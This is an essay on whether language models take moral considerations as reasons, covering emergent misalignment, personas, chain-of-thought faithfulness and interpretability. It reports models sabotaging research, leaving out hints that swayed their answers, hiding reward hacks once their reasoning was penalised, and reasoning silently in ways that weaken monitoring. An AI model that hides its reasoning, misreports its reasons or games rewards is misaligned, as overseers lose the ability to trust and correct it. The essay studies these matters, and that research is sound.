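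Evidence from inside the models supports the second reading of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues describe how other researchers found a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona" feature. Training on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active in response to unrelated questions. Suppressing such patterns has also reduced the misconduct. Betley and colleagues still consider the cause of the spread an open question.

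Misconduct can spread through training examples that contain no moral argument or other reason to mistreat people. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that contained a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training a second model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

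Anthropic's own results also contain signs of a persona. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude, although the reasons against sabotage are the same whatever the system is called. Its good conduct was apparently tied in part to a character called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the success of their stories partly to a change in the characters a model predicts an AI system will have.

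Liu, Bhatia and colleagues studied the spread of good traits on a larger scale in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four open models on 49 of them, one value per copy. They measured how far each copy had moved towards each of the 66 values, using dilemmas in which two values conflict. A score of 0.5 meant that training on one value had closed half of the remaining gap between the model's conduct and another value.

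Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the spread from one to the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Measures based on the models' internal activity while they processed examples of the values in use reached 0.45. This suggests that values spread along connections that their definitions don't reveal. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Someone's distress is a reason to be gentle with them but not to tell them conspiracy theories, though an agreeable character might do both.

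The low correlation is weaker evidence against the first reading than it seems, because a program that compares the wording of two descriptions does not measure whether one value gives reasons for the other. For example, respecting a patient's choices supports telling her the truth about her illness, though descriptions of the two might share few words. Even the better measure left much of the spread unexplained.

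The two readings are also compatible. On McDowell's account, a kind character consists largely in seeing other people's needs as reasons. If a network acquired that character in full, it would respond to need in new cases because of its persona. But it might learn only the manner of a decent adviser, in which case it could sound considerate about a stroke victim and still tell the driver to go on. Whether a network that has learned a persona tracks reasons therefore depends on which facts determine the persona's verdicts.

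### The same verdicts with different reasons

An experiment could separate the two readings by keeping the verdicts and the character the same while changing the reasons. Consider again Graff's robot, which has to stop a forgetful man from buying bread that will make him ill. In an invented version, every loaf in the training examples contains gluten and has a hard crust. One copy of a model learns to advise against each loaf because the man cannot eat gluten. Another gives the same advice in the same gentle tone, but explains that hard crusts hurt his teeth. The researchers then present foods that separate the two reasons and leave the choice to the model:

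| New food | Copy taught about gluten | Copy taught about crusts | If both learned only a caring manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crusty loaf without gluten | Allow | Advise against | Same answer from both |
| Soft roll made from wheat | Advise against | Allow | Same answer from both |

If each copy followed the reason it had learned, a shared persona could not explain the difference between them. The trading voyages experiment comes close to such a result, because two copies extended the same assignments in opposite ways. But their documents portrayed two different kinds of dispatcher, with examples of what each dispatcher did, so each copy may have learned which one to imitate.

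A copy that succeeds might only have learned to look for the word "gluten", without treating gluten as a reason. To test this, the researchers could tell it that the man was misdiagnosed and can eat wheat safely. If the copy treats gluten as a reason because gluten harms him, it should now allow the soft roll without further training. It should also advise against a food that was not in its training if told that the food would harm him in the same way.

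Anthropic's result needs a related control. Researchers could keep the good conduct in all 10,000 scenarios but swap the explanations, so that a refusal to blackmail somebody came with an equally earnest passage about falsified records. If misconduct still fell to about 3%, the tone or the general talk of ethics would explain most of the drop. If it fell only to 15%, as it did with examples without explanations, the match between reason and action would matter. Researchers could also check for a persona by changing the assistant's name and manner in the test scenarios, which should make little difference to a model that had learned the reasons.

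Experiments could also usefully test how firmly a model holds to what it has learned. Fleig-Goldstein (2025), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes that a system is committed to a norm if it can change its way of thinking when its limits change, and so continue to do as well as its resources allow. If the robot normally checks every ingredient but now has time to read only a few, a system committed to protecting the man would first check the ingredients most likely to contain gluten, whereas one with a fixed routine might start at the top of the list and run out of time. Fleig-Goldstein offers this capacity as a condition for holding AI systems accountable and as a guide to building systems with such commitments. A poisoner who wanted the man to eat gluten could search the list just as cleverly, so researchers would also need evidence about which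 reasons the system follows.

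## Stated reasons and the processing behind them

If the robot that shops with a forgetful man advises against the soft roll, its trainers have evidence that it learned about gluten rather than crusts, but they still don't know what produced this particular advice. Network C can respond to need, but it answers "stop" for the bleeding cyclist only because the description mentions blood. If moral judgment requires treating a consideration as a reason, we need evidence about the process behind each verdict. Language models seem to offer such evidence because they can write down their reasons.

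### What makes a chain of thought faithful

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each piece of text a model produces becomes part of its input for the next, so the written reasoning can help determine the answer. A model that has written "paramedics are already treating him" can use that sentence when it reaches its verdict. But the model also performs a long series of calculations to produce each piece of text, and these may settle the verdict before the first sentence of reasoning appears.

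*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model actually uses. Since that reasoning is hard to observe directly, researchers usually look for answers that the written steps can't explain. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether the driver should stop, citing the injury, and also answer "yes" when asked in a separate conversation whether she should drive on, citing the promise. A preference for "yes" probably explains the two answers better than the stated reasons do.

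Researchers can also edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, rephrased them and inserted mistakes. If somebody inserts "the man is only resting" and the model still answers "stop", its verdict did not depend on that part of the text. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues found the text's influence on the answer varied substantially from task to task. Even when the answer depends on the text, the text may leave out something else that affected the answer.

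### Hints that models leave out

In one 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues tried to bias models' answers by showing them several worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A), then asking a new one. The pattern made the models more likely to answer (A), but their explanations did not mention it. One question was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the pattern, a model said it was, explaining that Rooney is a footballer and that players do shoot from outside the 18-yard box. When the pattern favoured "implausible", the model chose that answer and explained that the phrase was not common in football.

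Those models had no special training in reasoning, but Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models that did in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer visible in the code that would mark the test. When a hint changed a model's answer, they recorded how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

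| Model | Tested by | Influential hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of the 12 | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of the 12 | Young | 89.9% |

Chen and colleagues found that the chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than the others, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In Young's study, a model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. The models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that played on agreement with the user and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

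Suppose a model answers "stop" in 100 cases, and an experimenter asks again, adding that a professor of ethics thinks the driver should drive on. The verdict changes in 40 cases, and the chain of thought mentions the professor in 12 of these, so the acknowledgment rate is 12/40, or 30%. But if 10 of the 40 verdicts would have changed by chance, the professor's opinion accounts for 30 changes, and the rate could be as high as 12/30, or 40%. The experimenter must also decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 answers in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models or studies mean little.

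Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. His conclusion that models recognise the hints' influence and suppress it in their answers goes beyond the evidence. An answer is normally shorter than the reasoning before it, and a keyword search does not distinguish a passing mention of a hint from an admission that it determined the answer. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

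Following a hint can be reasonable, since a professor's opinion is some evidence about what to do. But omitting the hint from the explanation leads readers to think that the model reached its verdict by weighing the injury against the promise. Even a high rate of acknowledging hints would not show that a model's stated reasons are generally the ones it used. The model might mention every professor's opinion the experimenters inserted and still cite the stranger's need when it was responding to the word "blood", which nobody had thought of as a hint.

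### Reasoning that never reaches the page

When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, it has to work through some of the steps in the text. The difficulty of the problems models can solve without writing has risen quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models answer competition mathematics problems without showing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had only solved problems that would take about 6 minutes at most, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Moral cases differ from mathematics, but most people need only seconds to see that the driver should stop. A model may well be able to weigh an injury against a promise without writing anything, in which case the reasoning it writes afterwards need not have contributed to the verdict.

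In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of this change. They found that models reason better without writing when they have lower perplexity (that is, predict text more accurately) after their initial training. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models wrote, can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that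 several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Penalising a model's bad reasoning can make its chain of thought less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run that trained a model's chain of thought directly. At the start, the model failed to mention 11.2% of its "reward hacks", in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. By the end, it failed to mention 36.4%, and signs of such hacks in its solutions had become more common.

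Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a different kind of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It made the chains of thought more useful to monitors for three models whose reasoning had become hard to read, and for some ordinary models too. But text can be informative about a verdict without giving the reason for it. Suppose network B learned to write "he is badly hurt" whenever the description mentioned blood and "he is fine" whenever it did not. A reader could predict every verdict from these sentences but would wrongly think B was responding to how badly he was hurt, rather than to the mention of blood.

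Chains of thought are still worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring them as potentially far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But chains of thought are better evidence of bad reasons than of good ones. If a model writes that it will break a promise because the grader won't notice, it has probably revealed something about its conduct, since its training is unlikely to have rewarded that admission. Writing about the supervisor's trust is weaker evidence, because the model may just have learned what a good answer looks like.

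### What taking a reason could be inside a network

In *“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a July 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that research on faithfulness has largely defined it by patterns of input and output. Philosophers of inference instead ask how a thinker interprets her evidence, and whether she draws her conclusion because of that interpretation. Buckner thinks these philosophers risk making inference too intellectual, but he sees practical reasons for engineers to study the philosophers' richer idea of reasoning if they want agents that can better judge how far to trust their own conclusions.

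The difference matters because even a fully faithful chain of thought might not give anybody's reasons. Network B could truthfully write "the description mentions blood, so the output is 'stop'". Someone who says she sneezed because of the pepper is also right about the cause, but she did not take the pepper as a reason to sneeze. Boghossian's taking condition requires a thinker to take her grounds as support for her conclusion, though she can be mistaken about that support. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) point out that a thinker who wrongly takes one thing to support another still takes it to do so, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees it.

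To satisfy the condition, a network would need an internal state that represents the stranger's injury as counting in favour of helping him. The same state should operate in many cases, such as on roads, in hospitals and at work, and altering it should change the network's verdicts as we would expect. Researchers would have to distinguish it from a state that represents only the injury, and from one that merely makes the output "stop" more likely. All three affect whether the network answers "stop" for the stranger, so researchers would need to ask it other questions too. The table shows the answers we would expect after they suppressed each state.

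| State suppressed | Is he badly hurt? | Should she stop for him? | Should she stop at a red light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the injury | No | No | Yes |
| Represents the injury as a reason to help | Yes | No | Yes |
| Makes "stop" more likely | Yes | No | No |

The state should also respond to argument. If an explanation leads the network to give head wounds more weight, a change in this state should be part of the cause.

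Other accounts of inference would have researchers look for something different. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a built-in rule that operates on the structure of representations is enough, so a network could infer without any separate representation of support. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea proposes a feeling that roughly tracks how reliable a pattern of inference is, which is more than a bare causal process but less than a belief about reasons. A network might have a counterpart, such as an internal signal that weakens when a kind of inference keeps failing, so that the network relies on that kind of inference less. Shea does not think such a feeling is enough by itself to make a transition something the thinker does.

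Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that language models, if they think at all, only associate and do not infer. They propose to tell association from inference by what can change a transition between thoughts. An argument will not stop someone from thinking of pepper whenever she hears "salt", but a detective will stop suspecting the butler if he learns that somebody planted the fingerprints. They hold that only the methods that change associations can change what language models do. Yet a model told that a loaf contains no gluten can withdraw its advice against buying it, with no new training. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the new sentence is another cue with its own associations, but then they need a way to show that the detective is not also just responding to a cue.

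### Tracing and altering the calculations

Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside networks, have run parts of such a test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

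The researchers also traced how the model produced some of its chains of thought. When a problem involved the square root of 0.64, the model's internal calculation matched its written steps. Another problem required it to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards from the user's answer and wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. Both written solutions look like ordinary arithmetic, and only the trace distinguishes them. On a moral question, a model might similarly start from the verdict the user seemed to want and then find considerations to support it. The traced examples are few and come from one model, so they show that both processes occur but not how often.

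Researchers have also altered states that seem to represent moral ideas. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on contrasting texts to find patterns associated with honesty, morality and power. Shifting the model's activity along such patterns changed how often it behaved immorally in text-based games. Suppressing the "toxic persona" feature in models trained on insecure code had a similar effect. This is good evidence that the states affect conduct, since the researchers changed them rather than only observing a correlation. But a change that improves a model's behavior in general doesn't show that the model takes one man's injury as a reason to help him. To show that, researchers would have to change the weight of a single consideration without changing the others.

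The contrasting texts also have to isolate the right idea, or the pattern may represent only a telltale word such as "innocent". Gottlieb and colleagues argue that, more fundamentally, part of a network could represent injuries as reasons without the network as a whole taking them as reasons. Similarly, the human visual system draws something like inferences when it works out an object's shape from the light reaching the eye, but the person who sees the object does not infer its shape. One sign that the whole network takes injuries as reasons would be an ability to use the same state for other purposes, such as criticising somebody else who drove past.

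### Asking a model about itself

Models can sometimes report on their own states. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) summarises experiments in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that tendency when asked. In another experiment, Lindsey injected the pattern of activity for a known concept into a model and asked it about its internal state. Models sometimes detected and named the concept, but very unreliably. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time in the best setting.

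Lindsey also put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked the model whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident. When he injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and to invent an explanation for it. Its answers therefore depended partly on its own previous states, not only on the text, as we would want from introspection. But the explanation was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

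Noticing a concept is also much easier than knowing why one reached a verdict. A more relevant experiment would suppress the state that represents an injury as a reason, then ask the model how it was judging the case differently. If the model reported giving injuries less weight without first seeing its new verdicts, it would have some access to its reasons.

### Holding a model to its word

Some philosophers think that nothing found inside a network could show that it gives reasons. Brandom holds that a judgment is a move in the game of giving and asking for reasons, and that whoever makes it takes on commitments. Sambrotta (2026) argues in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* that language models conform to the regularities of this game without playing it, so their outputs only simulate assertions.

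In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad tested Claude Sonnet by Brandom's standard. He asked it whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It recommended regulation, and one reason it gave was that such companions provide "genuine comfort". He then stipulated that long-term studies had found that the companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. The model acknowledged the conflict and wrote that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread, but it never withdrew the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that the model described how to revise a view but did not revise its own.

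This is a single conversation, and the model's caution was reasonable. Muhammad had made up the finding, so "if the data showed" was accurate. The comfort might also be genuine for some users even if the companions harm most of them. Muhammad concedes that people, too, forget what they said and gloss over reversals. A better test would use real evidence and check whether the model later relied on the discredited claim again.

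Memory makes such tests possible. Rousse analyses answerability as forming commitments, keeping them over time, detecting conflicts between them and revising them. An AI agent that schedules deliveries could do something like this. It might promise a courier that she will finish by five, and store the promise. If a late order arrived the next day, the agent would have to notice the conflict, then find another courier or ask her to release it from the promise. If she complained that it had ignored her chest pain the week before, it could store that correction too. Someone could then test whether it had learned more than a rule about chest pain by checking what it did when a different courier wrote that he felt faint.

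Fenoglio would not accept even perfect performance as proof of commitment. He thinks that being committed means holding a position in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another, and that no capability confers that position. People, rather than the model, decide whether its output is correct and answer for the consequences. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position, but denies that any test of behaviour could show that they have it.

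This is a plausible account of accountability, but a poor criterion of judgment. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Jim could not have testified against a white man in a Missouri court, yet when Huck plays a cruel trick on him, Jim judges it correctly and tells him so. Fenoglio could answer that Jim had a position among the people who listened to him, eventually including Huck. But Huck comes to listen because Jim's reproach is good. If people gain their position partly by showing that they can give reasons and respond to them, evidence about a model's abilities must be relevant to whether it should have a position too. It is harder to say what could count as a sanction for a model that loses nothing when people stop trusting it.

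### Comparison with people

People also misreport their reasons, as the experiments on choice blindness show. In *Chains-of-Thought, Inner Speech, and Artificial Epistemic Agency* (2026), Buckner compares chains of thought with inner speech, the silent talking to oneself that often accompanies thinking. He argues that neither gives direct access to the grounds of an inference, because the words need interpretation in both cases. A driver who sees an injured man and thinks "I can't just leave him" may be moved by his injury or by what her passenger will think of her, and the sentence doesn't show which.

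Buckner thinks that such words may be more useful for directing what comes next. A driver who tells herself to check whether the man is breathing will probably look, and a model that writes itself a similar instruction may follow it too. So a chain of thought could help a model reach a better verdict on a case even if it poorly explains the model's first reaction. Buckner finds larger differences between people and models in people's feelings of confidence and doubt about their own thinking, and in the stable way they adjust how they draw conclusions over time. He regards both as ambitious near-term goals for AI research, not as things that machines could never have.

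The evidence about networks is better in one respect, because researchers can suppress a state inside a network and ask the same question again, which nobody can do with the driver's regard for injuries. We credit her with reasons because she resembles us, her explanations mostly fit her conduct, and she changes her mind when we point out something she missed. But McDowell's dissociated pupil, whose correct numbers no longer seem right to him, shows a limit on what any intervention could establish. If researchers found a state that passed every test in the table, they would know that it made the network treat injuries as reasons. They might still disagree about whether anything seemed right to the network, and about whether judgment requires that.
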